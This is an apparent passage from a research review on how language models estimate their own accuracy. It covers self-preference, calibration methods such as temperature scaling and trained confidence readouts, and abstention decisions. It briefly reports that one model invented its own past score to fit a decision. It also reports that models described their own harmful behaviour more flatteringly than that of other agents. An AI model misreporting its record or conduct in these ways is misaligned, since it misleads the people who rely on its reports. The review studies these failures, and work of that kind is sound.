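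One side wins each debate and the other loses, so their true chances of winning add up to 100% and average 50%. A 73% chance may be right for one model, but an average of 73% across both sides of every debate is 23 points too high, whoever wins. This check is useful because the researchers had no reliable way to pick winners. Their AI judges disagreed with one another, gave different verdicts on the same debate, and favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. Even if that side did have an advantage, good forecasters would state 70% for it and 30% for the other, which still averages 50%.

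Prasad and Nguyen also say that both sides cannot have such high chances of winning. That is true of the actual chances, but two well-calibrated models can both state 75% if they have different information, and neither model has seen the other's closing speech when it states its final figure. Suppose that only model A is confident (states 75%) in a third of debates, only model B is confident in another third, and the confident model always wins. In the remaining third both are confident, and each wins half. Each model then wins 75% of the debates in which it is confident. Two calibrated models can both be this confident in at most a third of debates. The 61.7% for different models is far above this limit, but the figures for identical copies are close to it, so the averages are better evidence of error.

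A model's stated chance of winning depends on both the lead it predicts and its certainty about that lead. If a model predicts that it will beat its opponent by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 4, its chance of winning is 69%. If it predicts a lead of 8 points with a standard deviation of 16, the chance is also 69%. Against an identical copy, a model that predicted no lead would state a 50% chance however certain it was. An average of 64% therefore points to overplacement but doesn't show how large a lead the models predicted. The rise to 75% could come from a larger predicted lead or from more certainty about the same one.

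Arguing for one side may also inflate these figures, because a model may stay in the role of advocate when it estimates its chances, even in private. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, human college debaters gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average, almost the same as the models facing copies of themselves, though the human estimates varied much more. When the researchers asked models to consider why their opponent might win, stated chances rose by only 3 points over the debate, instead of the usual 10 or 11. Much of the usual rise may therefore come from focusing on one side of the argument. A cleaner test would give the speeches to a copy of the model that had argued neither side and compare its estimate with the debaters' estimates.

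The models also made little use of what they were told about their opponents. In the ordinary debates between copies, the prompt described the opponent as equally capable, and the models' opening estimates of their chance of winning averaged 64.1%. In an extra experiment, the prompt described the opponent as a highly skilled debater, which should have lowered the estimates, but they still averaged 63.9%. When models were told that the odds were exactly even, the average fell to 50.0%, but they may simply have repeated the number in the prompt.

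Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't fit the pattern. Its average opening estimate was 65% against other models but 43% against its own copy. It gave only 12 opening estimates against the copy, and they varied so widely that their average isn't distinguishable from 50%. Still, this result doesn't support the paper's statement that every model began overconfident.

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) provides weaker evidence from a guessing game. In the game, 28 models each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won. A player who expects the others to average 30 should choose 20, and one who expects everyone to reason perfectly should choose 0. Among the 21 models that adjusted to their opponents, the median choice was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. On average, their choices were 1.15 points lower against "AI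 models like you" than against other AI models.

The game measures what a model expects others to do, which need not involve a belief that it is better than they are. Kim nevertheless concludes that these models rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans. Choosing 20 against people is sensible because their most common guesses in earlier experiments were between about 22 and 33. A model that chooses 0 also has good reason to expect a similar model to do the same.

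### Personas in place of other people

Xu and colleagues followed Moore and Healy's design more closely, except that each model also played the "others". Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o each predicted how many of ten science questions an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person would answer correctly. They also answered the questions in each role.

The models predicted high scores for experts and low scores for laymen, but their accuracy barely changed with the role. By Moore and Healy's formula, the models underplaced themselves against experts and overplaced themselves against laymen. Llama and GPT-4o also overplaced themselves against the random person, while Claude was close to neutral.

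The trouble is that telling a model to play a layman doesn't remove its knowledge of physics. Suppose a model expects to get six questions right and gets five, whichever role it plays. It predicts nine for an expert and three for a layman:

| | Predicted score | Score of the model in that role | Overplacement against the role | Score of a real person | Overplacement against the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
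| Expert | 9 | 5 | −3 | 8 | 0 |
| Layman | 3 | 5 | +3 | 3 | +1 |

The model's prediction for the layman is exactly right, but the persona test counts it as a two-question error. Most of the apparent overplacement arises because the persona is a poor stand-in for a real layman.

The test shows that predictions can follow stereotypes. Llama and Claude also predicted lower scores when they played women than when they played men, although their accuracy hardly differed. Results from any test that identifies the "others" only by a label therefore call for caution.

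### Self-preference

Self-preference means favouring oneself, one's own work or things associated with oneself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) report 72 experiments on eight models. In the basic task, they gave a model a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked it to write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o paired the words in its own favour 98% of the time against Gemini and 90% of the time against Claude. Through the developer programming interface, the figures were 53% and 51%, where 50% means no preference.

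The researchers suspected that the second version lacked an instruction saying which model it was. Telling the model it was ChatGPT raised the figures to 94% and 91%. When told it was the competing model, it favoured that competitor in more than 99% of pairings. The preference also transferred to an invented model called Kingo. Instructions to be neutral barely reduced these effects.

The word task can't reveal overplacement because the model doesn't estimate its performance, and there is no actual result to compare with an estimate. Liking a name is different from predicting a score, just as a football fan can love her team and still expect it to lose.

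In another experiment, Lehr and colleagues asked models to rate the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. When they told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it gave the GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 and the Gemini-powered one 4.61. When they told it that it was Gemini, it gave them 4.57 and 5.12 respectively. The products were the same in both cases, so at least one ranking must have been wrong. As in the debates, we can tell this without knowing which ranking was correct. But the error concerns a product associated with the model, not the model's own performance on a task.

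The bias toward a model's own ideas did not appear in forecasts of research results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed and carried out changes to machine-learning programs. These three models and two others then predicted the effect of each change from the idea and the code. Models were only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own ideas (95% interval −0.06 to +0.08), after correction for each model's general optimism and the quality of the idea.

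This doesn't contradict the word experiments. The paper doesn't list the author of each idea among the information the predictors received, and GPT-4o's preference also vanished when nothing in the prompt identified the model. The average could also hide one kind of overplacement. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would make the results worse. A model that overrated the power of its own ideas would predict overly large gains in one half and overly large losses in the other, and these errors would cancel out.

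In other studies, models grade finished work. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five models score one another's explanations of payment risk out of 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own work 0.77 points above the other judges' average, and Grok 4 scored its own 0.71 above. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored theirs about 0.3 below. Hiding the names reduced these differences by about a quarter but didn't reverse them. Self-preference may not be universal, but this measure can't separate it from leniency, because a judge that gives everyone high scores also gives its own work a high score.

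*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) removes this problem with a grid in which 11 models graded conversations by all 11. For each model, the measure of self-preference is

(its score for itself − its average score for everyone) − (all judges' average score for it − the average of all scores)

This measure has the same form as the overplacement formula, but uses the judges' consensus in place of actual performance. All 11 values were positive and averaged 2.6 points. By comparison, the most lenient judge's average score was 32 points higher than the strictest judge's. The values approximate overplacement only if the other models' consensus is a good guide to quality.

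Questions with known answers avoid that assumption. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73% against other models, when its true win rate was 66%. Weaker models tended to underrate themselves. Moore and Healy's theory would predict the reverse, because noisy information should pull a strong model's estimate down towards the middle. DeepSeek-V3 tended to stick to its own reasoning when it was wrong, which may explain why it overrated itself. If so, the 7-point error comes partly from overconfidence in single answers, added up over many comparisons.

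### Generic self-descriptions

A model needs information about how it differs from other models to rank itself correctly against them. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models' descriptions of themselves contain this information. The researchers measured the behaviour of 12 model versions on nine evaluations, including how often a model abandons a right answer when the user objects. They had each model predict its own rates in different situations and correlated the predictions with its actual behaviour.

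| Source of the prediction | Given only a description | Shown the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking a model about itself did not. The average behaviour of the other models, which can be measured without asking the model anything, had a correlation of 0.53. So a model's description of itself is mostly a general account of how AI assistants behave.

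Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is close to overplacement, though it concerns conduct rather than test scores. A group of models can't all behave better than the group's average, so the difference is an error if "AI agents in general" means agents like those in the study. It may be partly justified if the phrase also covers less carefully trained systems. However, asking about AI agents in general removed most of the amount by which models understated their own measured behaviour, which suggests that the flattering self-reports were the main problem.

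Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked models that read images to predict their accuracy on 11 kinds of visual task. The 26 open models in this analysis predicted 84% on average but scored 72%. The strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18 points.

The researchers then checked whether the predictions reflected each model's particular strengths. They removed the part of both its predictions and its accuracy that other models' accuracy could explain, then correlated what was left. For the open models, this correlation averaged 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.28. A model's token probabilities on five questions of each kind correlated more strongly, at 0.26 (0.18 to 0.34). These probabilities therefore contain some information about where a model is weaker than others once it starts answering,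 but its earlier predictions contain little of it.

### The missing comparison between training stages

No published study appears to have measured overplacement before and after a training stage. Kim and Moon come closest, having trained three models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on kinds of visual task left out of that training. The models overestimated their accuracy by 13 to 16 points before the training, and their average predictions were within about 2 points of it afterwards. When Kim and Moon instead trained the same models on another model's accuracy, the predictions moved towards that model's level.

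Training the models on their own results didn't reliably teach them their relative weaknesses. When asked which of two unfamiliar kinds of task they would do better on, they chose correctly 48% to 68% of the time. Predicting from other models' average accuracy gave the right answer at least 94% of the time.

Kim and Moon never asked for predictions of other models' scores, so the effect on overplacement is unknown. Training that reduces overestimation could make a model underplace itself. For example, a model that overestimates both its own score and its peers' scores by 15 points doesn't overplace itself. If training reduces its overestimate of its own score to 2 points and leaves its estimate of its peers unchanged, it will underplace itself by 13 points.

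*Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that two models showed less self-preference after fine-tuning on the same chat data than the versions their developers had released. But the study measured how models judged answers, not how they predicted their scores would compare with those of other models.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap, because it could use the public checkpoints that Moon tested. A researcher would show each checkpoint a set of tests and ask it, in separate prompts, to predict its own score and those of several named peers. The checkpoint and the peers would then take the same tests. The peers would stay the same throughout, so that any change came from the checkpoint. The results might look like these invented figures:

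| Checkpoint | Expected own | Actual own | Expected peers | Actual peers | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70 | 50 | 65 | 55 | +20 | +10 |
| Preference tuning | 80 | 50 | 75 | 55 | +30 | +10 |
| RLVR | 80 | 65 | 75 | 55 | +15 | −5 |

In this example, preference tuning raises the model's estimates of its own score and of others' scores by the same amount, so overestimation grows while overplacement stays the same. RLVR then raises only the model's actual score, which turns overplacement into underplacement. Reporting all four scores (estimated and actual, for the model and for the others) would show which one caused the change.

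A checkpoint may have no information about models released after its training data was collected, so the peers it ranks itself against should include older, well-documented models and groups of people with known scores. The researcher could also give the checkpoint each peer's results on a different test. The questions are worth repeating with the names removed or swapped, because a name alone can change a model's preferences. Asking the checkpoint to predict the score of "a capable AI model" would show whether its prediction for itself was more than a generic one.

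Difficulty can also affect how models rank themselves against others, so the tests should range from easy to hard and include some on which the checkpoints score about equally well. Base models would need worked examples in the prompt, with varied scores so that the examples don't suggest a particular answer.

One way to infer how a model ranks itself against a teammate is to let it either answer a question or pass it to that teammate, but its choice may also depend on how the prompt is worded. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a game in which the model learns how accurate its teammate is before choosing. Claude Opus 4.1 kept reasonably good track of its teammate's accuracy but sometimes invented its own past score, apparently to fit the decision it was about to make. *Nudgeability* (2026) found that confident or doubtful wording in the prompt changed how often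 models delegated by a median of 20.6 percentage points, with only a weak link to whether they could solve the problem themselves. Training could therefore change how often a model delegates by changing how it responds to the wording, even if its predictions of its own and its teammate's scores stayed the same.

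## Whether correcting one measure of confidence changes the others

Developers who find that a model is overconfident usually correct the measure that is easiest to collect, such as token probability. Whether the other measures also improve depends on whether the correction adjusts a number the model has already produced or changes the model itself.

### Corrections made outside the model

Temperature scaling leaves the model alone. Suppose a model gives three possible answers the scores 4, 2 and 0. To turn scores into probabilities, we take the exponential of each and divide by the total. A developer then divides the scores by 2 to make the model less confident:

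| Answer | Score | Probability | Score divided by 2 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 86.7% | 2 | 66.5% |
| B | 2 | 11.7% | 1 | 24.5% |
| C | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |

Dividing by a positive constant can't change the order of the scores, so A is still the top answer and accuracy stays the same. If the developer applies the constant only to the probabilities that a program reads out, the model's text is still generated from the original scores. The text therefore contains the same stated confidence, the same predicted test score, and the same ranking of the model against others. An interval calculated from the token probabilities would become wider, but an interval written in the text would not. If the developer instead samples answers from the adjusted scores, A would appear in 67% of samples rather than 87%.

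Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) write in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that temperature scaling also leaves AUROC unchanged. This is strictly true only when there are two options. Suppose the answers to another question have scores of 2.7, 0 and 0. The model's confidence in its top answer is 88%, slightly higher than the 87% above. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers it to 66%, slightly lower than the 67% above, so the two questions swap places in the confidence ranking. Such swaps happen only between questions with similar confidence, and the effect on AUROC is usually small.

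Retraining does change the model, so only an experiment can show whether an effect on one measure spreads to the others.

### Token probability and stated confidence

Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The two measures had similar ECE, and in most cases it was slightly lower for stated confidence. But token probabilities tended to be higher, perhaps because the models had reasoned in writing first.

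Two measures of confidence can have similar ECE and still disagree on individual questions. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right in each half of a test. One measure is 90% throughout the first half and 70% throughout the second, and the other is the reverse. Both have an ECE of 0.20, but they differ on every question. In the four models that Kumaran and colleagues tested, the correlation between token probability and stated confidence was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

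Training can also change one measure of confidence without changing another. Moon found that token-probability overconfidence rose by nine points during preference tuning, while the share of answers with very high stated confidence did not rise. Puri and colleagues found that rewarding calibrated stated confidence did not consistently make a model's sampled answers more varied.

Some apparent evidence of transfer between measures comes from reading the same written number in two ways. When a model writes "95%", it picks the 9 from several possible digits, each with its own probability. If it had a 60% chance of writing 95 and a 40% chance of writing 75, the average is 87%, which retains information that the written number loses. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that these digit probabilities also carry useful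 information that the answer's token probability lacks.

Wang and colleagues added a fine-tuning stage to widen the range of stated confidences, then checked whether other measures also improved. When they calculated confidence from the digit probabilities, AUROC on math rose from 0.836 to 0.877. When they grouped repeated responses by answer and averaged the stated confidence within the most common group, ECE on math fell from 0.176 to 0.097. These gains show that the improvement doesn't depend on a lucky sample of the stated number. They don't show that the probabilities of the answers changed, because both measures are based on the confidence that the model was trained to write.

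*Confident in a Confidence Score* compares measures of confidence that don't use a written number. During ordinary supervised fine-tuning, average token probability rose on most outputs, whether or not the outputs had improved. A second measure, which checks how similar the outputs are when the model is run several times with random parts of the network switched off, tended to err towards underconfidence instead. However, this measure is a variance, which falls as the outputs become more similar, and the paper's other results suggest that the researchers didn't reverse its sign. If so, growing agreement would look like falling confidence, and the two measures may actually have moved together.

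### Estimates before and after reasoning

An estimate that a model makes before starting a problem tests for overestimation, while one it makes after answering is its confidence in a single answer. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models to give both, so their results offer some evidence on whether the two estimates become accurate together.

The models had 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. For each math problem, a model made 32 attempts. In each attempt, it wrote an estimate of its chance of being right, then its reasoning, an answer and a second estimate. The target for the first estimate was the share of the 32 attempts that were right, because the model made that estimate before working on the problem. The target for the second was 1 if that attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong. The reward combined the squared error of each estimate with the usual reward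 for correctness.

The first estimate was hard to train alongside the rest. All 32 attempts at a problem share the same target, so if the model writes 80% before every attempt, all the attempts get the same reward for that estimate and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Finlay and colleagues found that the first estimates collapsed to a few values. They therefore trained the first estimate without the second for 400 of the 500 steps in the smaller model and 100 in the larger one.

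Their calibration scores cover only the second estimate. But they also give the average of each estimate for right and wrong answers, and combining these averages with accuracy shows how far each estimate was from the actual success rate:

| Average confidence minus accuracy, in points | 7B, before reasoning | 7B, after | 30B, before reasoning | 30B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, similar to the training problems | −3 | −1 | +11 | +1 |
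| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +13 | +5 | +31 | +1 |
| TriviaQA | −4 | +8 | +32 | +11 |
| SimpleQA | +32 | +30 | +83 | +40 |

On GPQA, the larger model's average confidence in its answers almost matched its accuracy, but its average estimate before reasoning was 31 percentage points too high. On SimpleQA, its estimate before reasoning averaged 88%, but it got only 5% of the questions right. That estimate was also nearly the same for questions it got right (87.8%) and wrong (87.6%). A developer who checked only the model's confidence in its answers would have missed most of this overestimation. The smaller model's two estimates were much closer together, possibly because it was trained for four times as many steps on the first estimate alone.

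Finlay and colleagues didn't test whether training one estimate alone changes the other, since the versions they trained on a single estimate wrote only that estimate. They also swapped the two targets, training the first estimate to predict the outcome of the single attempt and the second to predict the group's success rate. This raised the second estimate's ECE for both models on the three tests outside math. For the larger model on GPQA, it rose from 0.025 to 0.143. But as they describe it, the swapped version trained for 400 steps on one estimate and 100 on both, while the larger model's normal version trained for 100 steps on one and 400 on both, so the schedule may explain part of the difference.

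A proper test would train only the second estimate, then ask for a prediction before the reasoning in a separate prompt. The prompt would need to be separate because the model in this study could see its first estimate when it wrote the second. Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning gave the worst signal before reasoning and the best one after it, which also suggests that the two estimates need separate checks.

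### A trained readout in place of a written number

Most methods for training stated confidence have the model sample a number as text. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, argue that this causes two problems. One is that sampling adds noise. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the model writes 50% half of the time and 90% the other half. Its confidence is right on average, but its expected Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.21 if it always wrote 70%. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the number it writes. A model can avoid this noise by always writing the same number for a given response, but in practice the models used only a few numbers overall, so many right and wrong answers received the same confidence.

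Sampling a number also limits how the model can learn. The sampled number jumps from one value to another, so the training algorithm can't calculate how a small change in the weights would change the number's error. It can only reward or penalise the numbers that the model happens to write.

Fan and colleagues replace the numerical confidence score with two new tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of both. Because this calculation involves no sampling, ordinary gradient descent can reduce its squared error.

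One of their comparisons needed no new training. They took several versions of Qwen3-8B that wrote their confidence as a number, and calculated an average from the digit probabilities instead. These are the results on math:

| Same model, two readings | ECE, written number | ECE, digit probabilities | AUROC, written number | AUROC, digit probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.472 | 0.442 | 0.644 | 0.765 |
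| Plain GRPO | 0.199 | 0.192 | 0.775 | 0.864 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.159 | 0.163 | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| Ma and colleagues' decoupled rewards | 0.217 | 0.188 | 0.848 | 0.858 |

Discrimination improved in every row, while calibration changed little. The models had information about which answers were right that their written confidence scores didn't fully reflect. Extracting this information did not make the confidence levels accurate, because more finely graded scores can still all be too high.

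To find out which part of their method mattered, Fan and colleagues changed the readout and the training separately, in one run each:

| Math | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number, Damani and colleagues' reward | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| Digit probabilities, trained by gradient descent | 67.6% | 0.251 | 0.671 |
| High and low word-pieces, trained only through the reward | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 |
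| Plain GRPO with a separate confidence output | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| Full method | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

The second row doesn't fit their explanation well. Using digit probabilities removes the sampling noise and allows gradient descent, so it should avoid both problems. But it gave worse calibration and discrimination than the ordinary written number. The choice of word-pieces must matter too, perhaps because digits already have other uses in a math solution.

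The separate output in the fourth row learned to predict whether answers were right, while the answers were trained only for correctness. It achieved most of the full method's improvement in calibration. A developer can therefore get a reasonably calibrated number from a model without training the model to write one. Fan and colleagues don't report what confidence the models with trained readouts would state if a user asked for a percentage, and it might still be far too high.

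Confidence did affect accuracy in the full method, which gives extra weight to confident mistakes and unexpected successes when it trains the answers. Removing this weighting lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 72.1% on math and from 61.4% to 57.2% on programming.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

Better confidence estimates are useful only if something acts on them. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models act on their own confidence when deciding whether to answer. They first gave four chat models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no way to abstain and recorded their confidence, then repeated the questions with "abstain" as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 64% to 69%. Its chance of abstaining was about 12 percentage points lower for every additional 10 points of first-round confidence, measured by rescaled token probability.

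Researchers tested for a causal link by changing the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They found 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which this preference was slight. They took the difference in average activity between the two groups, then added or subtracted it while the model answered new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

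The experiment shows that this activity affects abstention, but it doesn't fully isolate confidence. The researchers chose the two groups by the gap between the model's confidence in its answer and its probability of abstaining, so the difference in activity could include a tendency to pick the fifth option. They also estimate that shifts in confidence account for 67% of the effect, but their measure of those shifts includes the probability of abstaining, which is closely tied to the outcome they want to explain.

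*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models abstain more often when the penalty for a wrong answer is larger. Its test, RiskEval, gives a model a penalty between 0.1 and 100 points and asks it to state its confidence and either answer or abstain. Across ten models, neither stated confidence nor the abstention rate changed much with the penalty. Confidence shouldn't change, because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer more or less likely to be right, but abstention should have risen steeply. Telling the models to base their decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

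The researchers then applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves, rather than leaving the model to decide when to abstain. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, this improved every model's average score at penalties of 10 or more. They conclude that the models had useful confidence signals but failed to use them. However, all ten scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining. GPT-5-nano gained the most, and its average stated confidence was 51%, far below the 91% needed at a penalty of 10. Much of the improvement may have come simply from answering fewer questions.

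The two studies are compatible if a model has a cutoff that separates the questions it answers from those it declines, but barely moves that cutoff when the penalty changes. Suppose the cutoff is always 40%:

| Model's confidence | 20% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's decision at any penalty | Decline | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Best decision at a penalty of 1 | Decline | Answer | Answer | Answer |
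| Best decision at a penalty of 9 | Decline | Decline | Decline | Answer |

Confidence predicts this model's decisions perfectly, and changing it would change what the model does. The penalty has no effect at all.

The models Kumaran and colleagues tested abstained more when the prompt stated a higher threshold, so a fixed cutoff doesn't fully explain when they abstain. GPT-4o followed the instruction only loosely, however. In the fitted equation, the threshold at which it abstains half the time is 1.8 times its confidence minus 97.6. At 80% confidence, it would already abstain half the time at a threshold of 46%.

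The prompts differed in ways that could account for this. Kumaran and colleagues stated the required confidence directly and made abstaining a numbered option, whereas a model in RiskEval had to work out that a penalty of 9 implies a threshold of 90%. Their choice of models and prompts also favoured abstention. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions, and after Gemma rarely abstained with the original prompt, they chose the most effective of 20 paraphrases. These choices matter because wording alone can change abstention more than the threshold does, as Moon found.

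In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues tested, stated confidence and token probability each helped predict whether the model would abstain, even when the other was known. Stated confidence was, however, worse than token probability at identifying right answers. Correcting only stated confidence might therefore leave part of the decision to abstain unchanged, but they didn't test this by retraining the models' stated confidence.

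### When one measure improves and another gets worse

In all four of Moon's lineages, preference tuning made token probabilities more overconfident but improved the models' scores on short factual questions with a stated penalty. Whether a developer would call preference tuning harmful or helpful therefore depends on which result they look at.

One possible reason is that a model with a negative score can raise it just by answering fewer questions, even if its confidence in each answer stays the same. All of Moon's checkpoints still scored below zero at a threshold of 0.75, so the improvement didn't make them good at deciding when to answer.

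Moon also trained OLMo 3 to state better confidence, using the model's own rescaled judgement of whether its answer was true as the target. In two of three training runs, the model learned to state 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers. OLMo 3 gets roughly a third of these questions right, so 29% is close to its average accuracy. Training cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 50 points and improved the Brier score by 0.30. But averaged over the three runs, the model's AUROC was 0.29 lower than the target's. If the model answered only when its stated confidence met a threshold of 0.75, it would score exactly the same as if it never answered.

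This is an extreme case of the loss of discrimination that calibration rewards can cause, though Moon attributes it to training that failed to fit the target. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. In a single run, that model learned to use 14 different values and scored 0.074 higher than always abstaining at the same threshold. Teaching OLMo 3 to state lower confidence also seems to have had little effect on its answers. In the one run Moon checked, the model's accuracy when it had to answer every question fell by about one point.

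The table lists pairs of measures by whether they moved together or apart. Evidence is thinnest for pairs that involve different kinds of overconfidence.

| What changed | Other measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, through temperature scaling of the readout | Stated confidence, predicted score, self-ranking | Apart: the others can't change |
| Token probability, during preference tuning (Moon) | Stated confidence | Apart: only token probability rose |
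| Token probability, during preference tuning (Moon) | Score with a penalty for wrong answers | Apart: overconfidence worsened and the score improved |
| Stated confidence, through a calibration reward (Puri and colleagues) | Variety of sampled answers | Apart: no consistent change in variety |
| Stated confidence, through fine-tuning (Wang and colleagues) | Confidence from digit probabilities | Together, but both use the written number |
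| Confidence after reasoning, trained together with predicted success (Finlay and colleagues) | Predicted success | Apart in the larger model; training one alone is untested |
| Internal activity linked to confidence (Kumaran and colleagues) | Abstention | Together |
| Trained readout (Fan and colleagues) | Stated confidence | Untested |
| Confidence in single answers | Width of numerical intervals | Untested |
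| Predicted score | Certainty about that score | Untested |
| Predicted score, through training (Kim and Moon) | Self-placement | Untested: no predictions of others' scores |
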